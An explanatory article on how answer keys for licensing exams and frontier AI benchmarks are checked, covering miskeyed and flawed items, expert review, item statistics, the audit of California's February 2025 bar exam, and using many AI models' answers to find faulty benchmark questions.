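# Certifying the Answer Keys of Expert-Level Benchmarks

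## What is an answer key, and when does it become uncertain?

An answer key lists the answer that a test's writers consider correct for each question. Schools and licensing boards use answer keys to score tests, and so do researchers who measure artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These researchers call their tests benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with recorded answers that anyone can use to compare AI models. Once the key exists, scoring takes no expertise, because a clerk or a computer program can compare each response with the recorded answer and count the matches. If a recorded answer is wrong, the clerk or program will mark correct responses to that question as wrong for as long as the test stays in use.

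Test developers call a single question an item. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines the word broadly as any question, exercise or task to which a test-taker selects or constructs a response. An item comes with everything people need to answer and score it, including its wording, any figure and any answer options. Its key is the one answer that counts as correct. In a multiple-choice item, the wrong options are called distractors, and a good distractor attracts people who hold a common misconception. Subject-matter experts (people qualified in the field) write and review items.

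### Three ways a recorded answer can fail

One item from school physics is "At what temperature does pure water boil at sea level?" The options are 80, 90, 100 and 110 °C, and the key, 100, is correct.

Suppose someone types 90 into the key by mistake. The item is then miskeyed, meaning the question has a correct answer but the key holds a different one. Changing that one entry fixes the error.

Now restore the 100 and delete the words "at sea level". Water boils at a lower temperature where the air pressure is lower, and at an altitude of about 3,000 metres it boils near 90 °C. Someone who lives in a high Andean town and chooses 90 has as good a case as a Londoner who chooses 100. The key is then one of two defensible answers, and no change to the key will help, because the fault lies in the question. (The distractors matter here. Had the author offered 20, 40, 100 and 200 °C, the missing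 words would have done little harm, since only one of those is a boiling point anywhere people live. An item that asks for a typed number has no such protection.)

Finally, suppose the author wants to be more exact and asks for a typed answer to "At what temperature does pure water boil at a pressure of 300 pascals?" The question has no answer as written, because below about 611 pascals liquid water is not stable and ice turns straight into vapour as it warms. An author who puts 300 pascals into a standard formula for boiling points will still get roughly −9 °C, and may record it in good faith.

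The item without a pressure and the item with an impossible pressure are both flawed items, meaning that neither has a single correct answer as written. Flawed items are harder to catch than miskeyed ones. A reviewer who repeats the author's calculation will find a typing error but will confirm the −9 °C, and will notice the flaw only by checking whether the question itself is sound.

### Settled knowledge and frontier questions

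A licence is legal permission to practise an occupation, usually from a government agency. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes the aim of a licensing exam as making sure that a practitioner has at least minimum competence, to protect the public from harm. Test developers choose the content through a practice analysis, a study of what members of the profession do and need to know. The exam therefore draws mostly on knowledge that thousands of working practitioners share, and a licensing board that doubts a question can ask any number of them. The people who write the questions are established in the field, while the candidates are new to it. The board also doesn't need any particular very hard question, because it only has to decide who passes.

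Frontier benchmarks use questions that few people can answer, because easier tests no longer separate the leading models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that by early 2025 these models scored above 90% on popular older benchmarks, and a test on which every model scores nearly full marks does little to show which model is better. Three of the frontier benchmarks matter most for the problem of uncertain keys.

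GPQA, short for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A", has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation of a public library of evaluation code. Developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset that contains the 198 most challenging questions according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from pure mathematics to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. About 24% are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest require a short answer that matches the recorded one.

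FrontierMath covers most major branches of modern mathematics. It has had 338 problems since a large correction in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. For each problem, the model submits a small Python program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and receives one point or none.

Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that were difficult for current AI. The organisers tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question went forward only if the models on average did worse than random guessing. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this screen and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. However, an easy question with a wrong key can also pass, because models that give the true answer fail to match the key. When models do worse than chance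 on a question, the cause may be a very good distractor or a wrong key. The human reviewers have to determine which, because the screen cannot distinguish between them.

Few people can review such questions, and the work is slow. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist mathematician hours or even days. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said of some of the research-level problems that they were not really in his area and "looked like things I had no idea how to solve". A nursing board can ask many nurses to check a doubtful item, but only a handful of people, including the problem's author, may be qualified to check one of the hardest FrontierMath problems.

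### When the test-taker may know more than the key

Every score treats the test-taker as wrong whenever their answer differs from the key. This is sensible when a committee of senior nurses writes the key for a nursing student's test, because the committee knows more than the student. But the scoring procedure doesn't check whether the people who wrote the key still know more than the test-taker.

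The convention failed in a small case from FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, publishes a few problems as illustrations, and one of them, labelled PLD1, contained an error in its statement. Several models solved the problem as written and got 281718171540, which the scoring program marked wrong. In a 2026 entry in the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI acknowledged that this was the right answer to the misstated problem. Several models are unlikely to reach the same twelve-digit number by chance, so their agreement strongly suggested an error in the problem or its key, although models can also share a mistake. PLD1 was only an illustration, but errors were also common in scored problems, and the June 2026 correction dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath.

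We can calculate when the convention stops being reasonable. Let *a* be the share of items to which the test-taker gives the true answer, and *k* the share for which the key holds the true answer. Suppose for simplicity that the two err independently, and leave aside the items on which both are wrong. The test-taker is right and the key wrong on a share *a*(1 − *k*) of the items, and the reverse is true on a share *k*(1 − *a*). Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that the test-taker is right when the two disagree.

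Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a licensing exam's key is 99% correct and a candidate knows 75% of the answers. When the two disagree, the odds that the candidate is right and the key wrong, rather than the reverse, are 0.0075 to 0.2475, or about 1 to 33. If a frontier benchmark's key is 90% correct and a model gives the true answer 95% of the time, the odds are 0.095 to 0.045, or about 2 to 1 in favour of the model. The odds favour the test-taker exactly when its accuracy, *a*, exceeds the key's accuracy, *k*.

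Independence is a strong assumption, since a confusing question can mislead the author and the model in the same way. The larger problem is that nobody can observe *a* directly. A published score counts matches with the key, so errors in the key make it a less reliable measure of the test-taker's accuracy. The best GPQA Diamond result that Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while experts who had or were working towards doctorates reached 65% on GPQA. When a model scores this high, we can't safely assume that its remaining disagreements with the key are the model's mistakes, so someone has to examine them.

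### Validity and what it means to certify a key

In testing, validity refers to whether a score means what people take it to mean. It applies to how people interpret scores and what they do based on that interpretation, although in everyday speech people call the test itself valid or invalid. As the psychologist Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such". The same score can support one interpretation and fail to support another. A result of 96% on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that a model matches the recorded answers to hard science questions, but the claim that the model knows more science than the people who recorded them needs separate evidence.

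Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned this idea into a working method. Whoever wants to use a score sets out the chain of inferences that leads from the responses to the conclusion, and then looks for evidence for each link. Margolis and colleagues describe four links, which carry over to a benchmark without much strain:

- **Scoring:** a point means that the model performed correctly on the item.
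- **Generalization:** the result on these 198 questions would hold for other questions of the same kind.
- **Extrapolation:** the result tells us something about scientific work outside the test.
- **Interpretation and use:** the result justifies a decision, such as letting the model check a laboratory's calculations.

Every link has to hold, so more ambitious claims require more evidence and are harder to validate, as Margolis and colleagues note. For professional exams, they find evidence on scoring and generalization much easier to produce than the rest. Extrapolation is the hard part, and for licences some of the evidence can't be collected, because candidates who fail never receive a licence and nobody can observe how they would have practised. Frontier benchmarks have the same problem with extrapolation, but they also have a problem with scoring, which licensing boards can usually handle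 routinely. If the key is wrong, a point no longer means a correct answer, and no study of the later links can correct that.

In Messick's vocabulary, a test's construct is what it sets out to measure, such as knowledge of chemistry. Messick warned that a question can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when dense prose trips up poor readers on a science test, or easy for unrelated reasons, as when a stray clue gives the answer away. A question with a wrong answer key has both problems, because everyone who knows the chemistry loses a point and anyone who makes the same mistake as the question writer gains one.

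Certifying a key means giving evidence that each recorded answer is correct and that the question as written admits no other. A contributor's reputation does not establish either claim for a particular item. Humanity's Last Exam required contributors to submit a detailed solution with every question, along with their name and institution. A reviewer can retrace the steps of the solution, but it comes from the person who wrote the question, and someone who overlooked a missing condition in the question will usually overlook it in the solution too. Stronger evidence comes from a check that does not rely on that solution, such as a second expert solving the item without seeing the key, or a computation by a different method.

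### Why research on oversight needs known answers

Answer keys are also needed to test scalable oversight, which covers methods that aim to let people, or weaker AI systems, reliably judge the work of stronger AI systems. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who could not have found the answer alone. Researchers test these methods by choosing questions that are too hard for the judge, giving the judge the AI's help, and counting how often the verdict is correct. They need known answers because a judge may feel equally convinced whether the AI's help led to the right answer or a wrong one. GPQA suits these tests because skilled non-experts with web access scored only 34% on it, as Artificial Analysis reports, which leaves a lot of room for the AI's help to improve the result. If the key is wrong, however, a judge whom the AI has persuaded of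 the correct answer is recorded as having been deceived.

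## How do licensing boards check a question before it counts?

A doctor with an M.D. degree must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before a US state medical board will grant a licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) run the exam together. It has three parts, called Steps, and most of its questions are multiple-choice. *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009) describes how these questions go from first assignment to scored use. Its figures are old, but NBME's current outline of how it makes an exam has much the same stages.

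### One question's route into the medical exam

Work starts from a blueprint that defines what the exam will measure and which topics it will cover. Candidates take the USMLE year-round, so each Step needs many thousands of items to make many versions with little overlap. Staff check this pool for topics with too few items. If heart failure is one of them, a committee of physicians and other content experts gets the assignment, and one member, who writes about 50 items that year, writes the new one at home.

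New committee members first attend a workshop lasting several days, where NBME staff teach them how to write questions. They need the training because an expert on heart failure can still write a question about it that has two defensible answers. In 2009, more than 300 experts served on about 40 USMLE committees for a small honorarium. NBME now counts more than 400 experts on committees across all its assessments.

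A staff editor checks that the new item comes with a key and removes wording that might confuse candidates or give the answer away. The edited version goes back to the author, who has to verify the correct answer again. On the rare occasions when author and editor can't agree on the wording, both versions go to the committee.

The committee meets for three days. Authors read their items aloud, and the members decide whether to accept, rewrite or delete each one. An editor has already gone through the items, and the members refine the wording as they go. They typically accept at least 90% of the items, so the meeting seems to serve more to revise items than to reject them.

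An accepted item still doesn't count towards anyone's score. It goes through pretesting, which means that real candidates answer it unscored, mixed in with scored items and without knowing which is which. At least 200 candidates answer each item, and staff then calculate two numbers. Item difficulty is the share of candidates who give the keyed answer, so a higher number means an easier item. Discrimination is the correlation between answering the item as keyed and doing well on the test as a whole. Under the 2009 rules, an item went forward only if its difficulty lay between 30% and 97% and its discrimination was positive. (How these numbers expose a wrong key is the subject of the next section.)

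Pretesting is also the first blind check of the key, because candidates answer the item without seeing the key. NBME and the 2009 article describe no earlier step that requires anyone to do this. The candidates, however, know less than the people who wrote the item.

A second committee, with members from several disciplines, then reviews the item and its statistics. The committee can approve it for scored use, delete it or return it to the writers for major changes. Even an item that needs only minor changes must be pretested again. This is sensible because small edits to the options can change how candidates respond in ways that are hard to predict.

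Approval lasts three years. A committee then checks whether the item is still accurate and relevant, so committees review about a third of the scored pool every year. A correct key can become wrong, for example when a new drug replaces the one doctors used to prescribe first. These reviews continue until the committee retires the item, as NBME's *Journey of an Item* describes.

### The best answer, and the answer with the options covered

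NBME writes its exams in the one-best-answer format. Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues (2021), in *NBME Item-Writing Guide*, illustrate it with a question about a 32-year-old man whose arms and legs have grown weaker over four days, shortly after a respiratory infection. Examinees must choose the most likely of five diagnoses. The key is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The other four diagnoses are somewhat likely, but Billings and colleagues defend the key on the grounds that "experts would all agree" on which is the most likely.

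The key therefore means that Guillain-Barré syndrome fits the patient better than the other four diagnoses, not that the patient certainly has it. Experts can make this comparison only if all the options lie on one scale, such as from least to most likely. If a list mixes a statement about inheritance with one about treatment, they have no common basis for ranking the options.

NBME also used to set true-false items, in which candidates marked every statement that was true. The guide illustrates the problem with these items using a question about ventricular septal defects, which are holes in the wall between the heart's two lower chambers. The question lists four findings and asks which of them the defects "are associated with" in children. The answer depends on the severity of the defect, the child's age and any earlier treatment, so experts who make different assumptions will mark different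 findings. The boiling-point question had the same fault because it didn't give the air pressure. According to Billings and colleagues, reviewers quite often changed the keys of true-false items, and they rewrote or discarded these items far more often than items in other formats.

Writers can also test an item by covering the options. A knowledgeable test-taker should usually be able to answer correctly from the case and the question alone. The guide recommends this mainly as a check that the question is clear, but it can also test the key. With the options hidden, a reviewer can't simply rank them and may suggest an unlisted answer that is better than the key, which the author would not otherwise have learned of. The guide tells authors to try the test on their own items, but it is weakest there because they already know the intended answer.

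### How the bar and nursing exams differ

Most US states use the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a 200-question multiple-choice test, as part of the exam for new lawyers. *MBE Test Development* (Hill, 2015) describes how the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) produces it. Each of the seven subjects has a drafting committee of five to seven law professors, judges and practising lawyers. Once a committee has agreed on a question, two outside reviewers who took no part in drafting it send written comments.

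Hill calls both outsiders content experts. But Joanne Kane (not the theorist Michael Kane) and Southwick (2019), who also worked for the NCBE, say that one is a law professor who teaches the subject, while the other is generally a judge or practising lawyer who may have no particular expertise in it. The judge or lawyer can still assess whether the facts are realistic and whether a new lawyer ought to know the answer, but could easily miss an error in a fine point of property law. So an item may have only one specialist reviewer from outside the committee that drafted it.

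The committees make up for some of this by rechecking the key. After pretesting, staff pick the scored items for a future exam, and the committee reviews them at two successive half-yearly meetings, confirming each time that every item tests current law and that its recorded answer is correct. After the exam, but before candidates receive scores, staff look for items with odd results or complaints, and committee members discuss these by teleconference and check the recorded answers again.

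This process takes a long time. By the time the February 2016 exam went to the printer in autumn 2015, the NCBE had printed the July 2016 exam and chosen questions for July 2017. California, which replaced the MBE with its own questions in February 2025, had only months to prepare them.

Nurses in the United States take the NCLEX, which belongs to the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). In *The NCLEX & REx-PN Depend on You*, NCSBN invites practising nurses to apply as item writers or reviewers. The reviewers check that the content is accurate and that each item has only one correct answer, according to *Who Writes the NCLEX*. NCSBN's *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan* sets out a three-year cycle for renewing the exam's blueprint, beginning with a survey of what nurses do at work.

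Some nursing exams also tie each key to published sources. The Gerontological Advanced Practice Nurses Association (GAPNA) describes a certification exam in which every question has up-to-date supporting references, including a core curriculum for the field where one exists. A later reviewer can use the references to check the key without trusting the author's memory, and the board has a reason to reopen the question when a new edition of a cited textbook or guideline appears.

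### What the testing standards require

American test developers share a rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. As NCME's *Testing Standards* explains, three associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists have published it jointly since 1966. The current edition dates from 2014. Cizek, Germuth and colleagues (2016), in *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*, matched its numbered standards to the steps of building an exam. Five of them bear directly on the key:

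- **4.6 and 4.8** deal with expert review. Developers have to document the reviewers' qualifications and, under 4.8, the instructions and training they received. Standard 4.8 accepts statistical analysis, expert judges or both.
- **4.7** requires a record of how the developers wrote, reviewed, tried out and selected the items.
- **4.9** covers pretesting. The people who try out the items should resemble the intended test-takers as closely as possible.
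- **6.9** covers scoring. Whoever scores the test has to set up quality control, document it and monitor the results.

*Quality Control for Scoring Tests Administered in Continuous Mode* (Allalouf, Gutentag and Baumer, 2017) turns Standard 6.9 into a routine for exams that run all year with few candidates on any one day. Its monthly checks include verifying that the answer key is correct. These exams have no single results day on which a wrong key would stand out, so the error could lower candidates' scores for weeks.

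These requirements cover procedure. None sets a minimum number of reviewers, a required level of agreement among them or a maximum share of wrong keys. Cizek and colleagues warn that an exam can satisfy every element of their checklist and still be poor. For instance, it can report its reliability as required even if the figure is extremely low. Similarly, a board can fully document its reviewers and their training without ever estimating its key error rate, the share of its items that are miskeyed or flawed.

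A joint committee is revising the *Standards*, but the 2014 edition remains in use. NBME (2024) announced in February that Ye Tong, one of its senior vice presidents, would co-chair the committee. The associations named the committee's members in June, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The committee has since presented proposed changes to the chapters on developing, administering and scoring tests and asked for comments. Respondents to a survey about the revision asked for guidance on AI and automation, among other things, according to *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards*.

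Accreditation adds an outside inspection. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits programmes that certify people in an occupation. (Certification is usually voluntary, while a licence is a legal requirement.) Peers judge whether a programme complies with NCCA's standards (NCCA, 2016). The 2004 version, since replaced, already required review by qualified subject-matter experts and a systematic plan to limit content errors. Under the current Standard 13, a programme also has to document each expert panel's responsibilities, how it recruits panel members and which professional characteristics they need, according to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *NCCA Guidance* (2024).

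The international equivalent is ISO/IEC 17024, a standard for organisations that certify people. Its 2012 edition requires them to reconfirm at justified intervals that each exam is fair, valid and reliable, and to correct any deficiencies they find. Like the NCCA rules, it leaves the programme's appointed experts to decide whether each answer is correct.

### Faults that get past the experts

The best-known evidence on bad questions in medical exams is a 2005 study by Steven Downing, a researcher in medical education. Three raters reviewed four basic-science exams for first- and second-year medical students without seeing the students' results. Between 36% and 65% of the questions on each exam broke at least one accepted rule for writing test questions. Across the four exams, 646 students passed when scored on the well-written questions, and 575 passed when scored on the others. Downing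 estimated that 10 to 15% of the students who failed would have passed if the school had removed the badly written questions.

Downing counted faults such as confusing wording and stray clues, which a question can have even when its key is correct, so these figures are not a key error rate. The exams were also set by a school for its own students, and such exams rarely get the several committee reviews and the pretest that a USMLE item goes through. But the study does show that people who know their subject well often write poor questions about it. It also found that the faults had little effect on the usual whole-test statistics, such as score reliability, so a school that looked only at those statistics would have missed the faults.

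Adding reviewers helps less if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of first drafts are miskeyed or flawed, and that each item goes through three reviews, each of which catches 70% of the remaining faults. If the reviewers' misses are independent, about 0.14% of items, or roughly 1 in 740, are still faulty after the third review. Now suppose that every reviewer misses the same half of the original faults, because they all learned the same simplification from the same textbook, and that each review still catches 70% of the others. The share rises to about 2.6%, or 1 in 39, and a fourth reviewer with the same training would hardly lower it. An outside law professor who reviews a bar exam item is valuable mainly because they weren't in the meeting where the committee convinced itself of the answer.

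### Why the process needs an existing consensus

Each of these checks compares the question with something outside it. Committee members compare the key with what they and their colleagues would do, the nursing reviewer may compare it with a textbook, and the pretest compares it with the answers of candidates who have studied the same material. These comparisons are of little help if the profession has no settled view. Two specialists who disagree about a treatment will still disagree after reading the item aloud, and the textbook may report both opinions.

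Boards can usually avoid the problem by dropping the question, since they don't depend on any particular one. Hill reports that a bar exam committee will retire or rewrite an item that goes into an area of law "too nuanced for a test of minimum competence". The USMLE's statistical limits have a similar effect. Under the 2009 rules, an item that only 20% of candidates answered as keyed would not have reached the second committee, whether its key was wrong or it was just very hard.

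Humanity's Last Exam selected questions in almost the opposite way, by screening out those that leading models could answer. Its organisers couldn't drop questions that hardly anyone can answer, because they wanted those questions. A pretest would be just as hard to arrange. A board can give a new item to 200 candidates during a regular exam, but nobody can find 200 people able to attempt a research-level FrontierMath problem.

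Even where a consensus exists, these checks establish only that the key agrees with it. Around 1980 most doctors believed that excess acid and stress caused stomach ulcers. An exam question with that answer as its key would have passed every committee, and the strongest candidates would have chosen that answer in the pretest. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium caused most ulcers. The old key was defensible for a licensing board, which wanted to know whether new doctors had learned the accepted practice of the time. It would have been a bad key for testing whether someone understood ulcers better than the profession did, because anyone who had worked out the bacterial cause would have lost the point.

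## How do test-takers' answers expose a wrong key?

After a pretest or an exam, staff can see which option each candidate chose on each question. If a key is wrong, candidates who know the subject will mostly be marked wrong on that question, and they will tend to be the people who did well on the rest of the exam. A few hundred answer sheets are usually enough to show this pattern.

### Difficulty and discrimination

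Staff start with the two numbers from the USMLE's pretest, item difficulty (the share who gave the keyed answer, written *p* below) and discrimination. Testing programmes usually calculate discrimination as a point-biserial correlation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case where one variable has only two values (a point or no point) and the other has many (the total score):

*r* = ((*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

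*M*₁ is the average total score of the candidates who gave the keyed answer, *M*₀ is the average for everyone else, and *s* is the standard deviation of all total scores. The sign of *r* depends only on which group has the higher average.

In an invented set of results for the boiling-point question, with its key mistyped as 90 °C, 80% of candidates choose 100 °C and average 67 marks on the whole test. Another 10% choose 90 °C and average 55, the last 10% average 53, and the standard deviation of the test marks is 10. Candidates who didn't choose 90 °C average about 65.4, so the discrimination is ((55 − 65.4) / 10) × √(0.1 × 0.9), or about −0.31. With the same answers and the key corrected to 100 °C, it would be ((67 − 54) / 10) × √(0.8 × 0.2), or +0.52.

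How to interpret *r* depends on the share of candidates who answer as keyed and on the number tested. If total scores follow a bell curve, *r* can't exceed about 0.80 on an item that half the candidates answer as keyed, or about 0.55 on an item that 8% do. When the true correlation is zero, the calculated one will typically be off by about 1/√*n* by chance, where *n* is the number of candidates. That is 0.07 for the 200 candidates in a USMLE pretest, so an item with an *r* of −0.05 there could easily be sound.

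A teacher without statistical software can get much the same information from a high-low table, which groups candidates by total score and counts how many in each group chose each option. *Trusting Your Test Results* (2018), a short guide for medical educators, gives an example in which 68% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers chose the correct answer. The guide treats an item as too easy if more than 95% of candidates answer it correctly and too hard if fewer than 30% do. It also advises teachers to find out why whenever nearly as many candidates choose a distractor as choose the key.

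### Reading the options one by one

Distractor analysis looks at who chose each option marked wrong. On a miskeyed item, typically few test-takers choose the keyed answer, another option is popular, and strong candidates prefer that option.

Testing organisations rarely publish the data needed to see this on a real exam. California is an exception, because the state's Supreme Court asked how the questions on its February 2025 bar exam had performed. The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed that April, lists the share of candidates who chose each option on 52 of the 200 multiple-choice items. Six of them show how differently a suspect item can look:

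| Item | A | B | C | D | Credited | Difficulty | Discrimination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real property | 68% | 8% | 5% | 18% | B | 0.08 | −0.12 | Not scored |
| Criminal law, first item | 56% | 13% | 18% | 11% | C | 0.18 | 0.14 | Scored |
| Torts | 1% | 34% | 1% | 64% | D | 0.64 | −0.03 | Not scored |
| Constitutional law | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% | A | 0.03 | −0.08 | Not scored |
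| Contracts | 22% | 30% | 40% | 7% | A and C | 0.62 | 0.11 | Not scored |
| Criminal law, second item | 5% | 4% | 90% | 1% | C | 0.90 | 0.20 | Not scored |

The property item looks most likely to have a wrong key. 68% of candidates chose A, more than eight times as many as chose the keyed answer, B. The formula implies that those who chose B scored on average about 0.44 standard deviations below everyone else. The State Bar didn't publish the average score for each option, so we can't confirm that the strongest candidates chose A, but we suspect they did because so many candidates chose it.

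On the first criminal law item, too, another option was more popular than the key, with 56% choosing A and only 18% choosing the keyed C. But those 18% scored about 0.36 standard deviations *above* the rest. This is how a hard question with a correct key and a tempting distractor should look, and the State Bar scored the item. From the option shares alone, it would have looked nearly as suspicious as the property item.

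The constitutional law item has negative discrimination because the exam software apparently failed to deliver it properly, not because of its legal content. Only about 4% of candidates have a recorded answer for it.

An item's difficulty should equal the share of candidates who chose the keyed option, but the contracts item has a difficulty of 62%, and no option drew that share. The figure is the sum of A (22%) and C (40%), so the scoring credited two answers, which makes the item flawed. The State Bar argued that crediting several options does not harm the exam's reliability, and the item was due to count until the scorers learned of a lawyer's doubts about its legal accuracy.

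### A new bar exam in six months

California dropped the MBE because the State Bar wanted a remote option, mainly to save money, and the NCBE doesn't allow candidates to take the MBE remotely. The State Bar signed a contract with Kaplan, a test-preparation company, in August 2024. That left six months to write and check questions, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). The NCBE may take three years to write and check its questions.

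Kaplan wrote 117 of the 200 items. Another 54 came from the State Bar's question bank for its first-year law students' exam. In October 2024 staff noticed that these questions left gaps, for instance on the constitutional limits on police searches, and asked ACS Ventures to fill them. ACS was the State Bar's psychometric contractor, responsible for analysing how well the exam worked as a test. It drafted 29 items with ChatGPT and tidied their structure, but did not check whether they were legally accurate. It then ran the panels that reviewed all the items, and after the exam it analysed how they had performed and recommended which to score. The State Bar's executive director and board did not know that ACS was using AI, and the auditor could find nobody still at the State Bar who knew who had made the decision.

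The 17 panel members reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, which is good practice. The later checks were less thorough. The NCBE uses two outside experts for each of its seven subjects, but the State Bar assigned one expert to check all 200 items across every subject. It didn't send him 23 items that it had already tried out in an experimental exam in November, partly because it wanted to keep their wording, and so their statistics, unchanged. Twelve days before the exam, he finally went through all 200. He found 60 that needed small corrections and six that might be legally inaccurate, but the State Bar had already loaded the questions onto the exam platform and didn't change them.

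The November trial had covered only 49 items, and the State Bar used the best 35 in the real exam. No candidate had seen the other 165 before then, so the exam was also the pretest for most of its items.

In its analysis afterwards, ACS flagged 40 items. Of these, 23 had low or negative discrimination, 14 were too hard, 9 were too easy, and 12 had options that hardly anyone chose (18 items had more than one problem). The California State Auditor (2026) reported that 13 of the 29 AI-drafted items (45%) were flagged, compared with 16% of Kaplan's items and 15% of those from the first-year exam.

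These flag rates are not key error rates, since an item can be flagged as too easy and still have a correct key. Negative discrimination is a closer measure of key errors. It appeared in six of the 29 AI-drafted items (21%), nine of Kaplan's 117 (8%) and two of the 54 first-year items (4%). The mix of subjects doesn't explain the higher flag rate among AI-drafted items. Half of them were on criminal law, and figures from the California State Auditor show flags on eight of those 14 but only one of the 15 other criminal law items. However, the topics within criminal law differed because ACS was filling gaps, and 29 items is a small sample from one contractor working in a hurry with the ChatGPT of late 2024.

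To decide which items would count, ACS first removed all 17 with negative discrimination, including its own six. It removed eight more to leave 25 in each subject. The State Bar then told ACS about the expert's legal concerns about six items. ACS had already removed two of them, so it removed the other four, which left 171.

The cutoff at zero was a little crude. About 3,900 people took this part of the exam, so chance alone moves an item's discrimination by about 0.016, and five of the 17 items lie within twice that distance of zero. Removing the 29 items raised the reliability of the multiple-choice section from 0.87 to 0.89. Reliability measures how consistently the questions rank the candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is real, but it doesn't show that the removed keys were wrong, because items that correlate negatively with the rest lower reliability even when their keys are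 right.

### The audit and the State Bar's reply

The California State Auditor reported in July 2026 that the review process had serious weaknesses and that ACS's several roles created at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. It objected to staff introducing AI-drafted questions without telling the leadership, but not to AI-drafted questions as such. The State Bar still counted 19 of the 40 flagged items towards scores, because it needed them to cover the required topics and judged that they did not harm reliability.

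The auditor also concluded that the reviews worked poorly, because of the 29 items that ended up unscored, the panels had approved 12, and the expert had no complaint about 16 even in his final check. I put less weight on this comparison than on the rest of the audit, because removal is a poor measure of whether an item was bad. On two of the property items that ACS dropped to balance the subjects, 90% of candidates chose the keyed answer and the discriminations were 0.20 and 0.30, so a reviewer who approved them probably made no mistake.

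In its reply, the State Bar of California (2026) agreed with all the recommendations, which include a standard review process for every question and a separation of contractors' roles. It disagreed with some findings but didn't say which, citing its lawsuit against Meazure Learning, the company that ran the exam. It has since planned for three experts in each subject. It has also recommended that California adopt the NCBE's new national exam in 2028. If California does, the State Bar may not need to write multiple-choice questions.

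Most of the publicity about this exam concerned how it was run. Meazure's software crashed and froze, and candidates complained of proctors who didn't know the rules. To compensate, the State Bar's examiners set the multiple-choice pass mark at 114 out of 171 instead of the 120 that ACS's psychometrician had recommended. The lower pass mark, estimated scores for missing answers and more lenient marking of the written part together raised the pass rate from about 36% to about 65%. The auditor attributes that rise to the technical and administrative failures, so it is not evidence about the quality of the questions or their keys.

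### What a flag leaves open

Nobody has published a finding on whether the property item's key was wrong. The statistics can't settle it, because a correct key can produce the same pattern. Suppose a question depends on a rare exception to a well-known rule. Candidates who have learned the rule but not the exception will confidently choose the rival option. Candidates who have learned neither will guess, and some of them will choose the keyed answer. The keyed answer then attracts weaker candidates than the rival does, so discrimination is negative even though the key is right. Only someone who reads the question and knows the law can distinguish this case from a typing error in the key.

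Statistics can also miss bad keys. All six items with possible legal inaccuracies had positive discrimination, so none was among the 17 with negative discrimination. The second criminal law item in the table looks healthy, with 90% of candidates choosing the keyed answer and a discrimination of 0.20. Two of the six had been among the best performers in the November trial. The expert only called the inaccuracies potential, so some of these keys may have been correct. But if law schools teach the same mistake that is in the key, the item will discriminate well, as the old question on stomach ulcers would have done.

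The method also needs some test-takers who know the answer. If everyone guesses on a four-option item, about a quarter will choose the key and discrimination will be near zero, whether or not the key is right. If the question asks for a typed answer and nobody matches the key, *p* is zero, so *M*₁ can't be calculated and the formula gives no result. The screen for Humanity's Last Exam favoured questions close to this situation.

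This method is also circular, because the total score that separates strong candidates from weak ones comes from the same answer key. One wrong key among 200 barely changes the ranking. But if a large share of the items are faulty, as on FrontierMath before its correction, the ranking becomes doubtful, and an item with a correct key could look out of line with the others.

### Using AI models as the test-takers

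Benchmark developers can't pretest their hardest questions on people, but they can run many AI models on those questions and look for the same patterns. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this for nine benchmarks, using recorded answers from 40 to 91 models on each.

The Stanford team start from the common practice of reporting a model's average score as a summary of its ability. They show that this is legitimate only if a single ability θ lies behind all the answers and the chance of answering item *j* correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*ⱼ)), where *z*ⱼ is the item's difficulty. (This is the Rasch model, which California's psychometrician used to estimate missing answers.) The chance rises with ability on every item, so any two items must have a positive or zero correlation across models. An item's covariance with the total score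 is its own variance plus its covariances with all the other items, so it must be positive too. An item that breaks this pattern is therefore worth checking. Its key may be wrong, or the assumption of a single ability may be, since a benchmark that mixes different skills can produce negative correlations even when every key is correct.

For each benchmark, Truong and colleagues ranked the questions by their average correlation with the others. Reviewers, including licensed medical professionals for the medical questions, then read the 50 most suspicious. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had flaws. An earlier review of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, had found faults in 88 of the 997 questions used here, so a random sample of 50 would have included four or five faulty ones.

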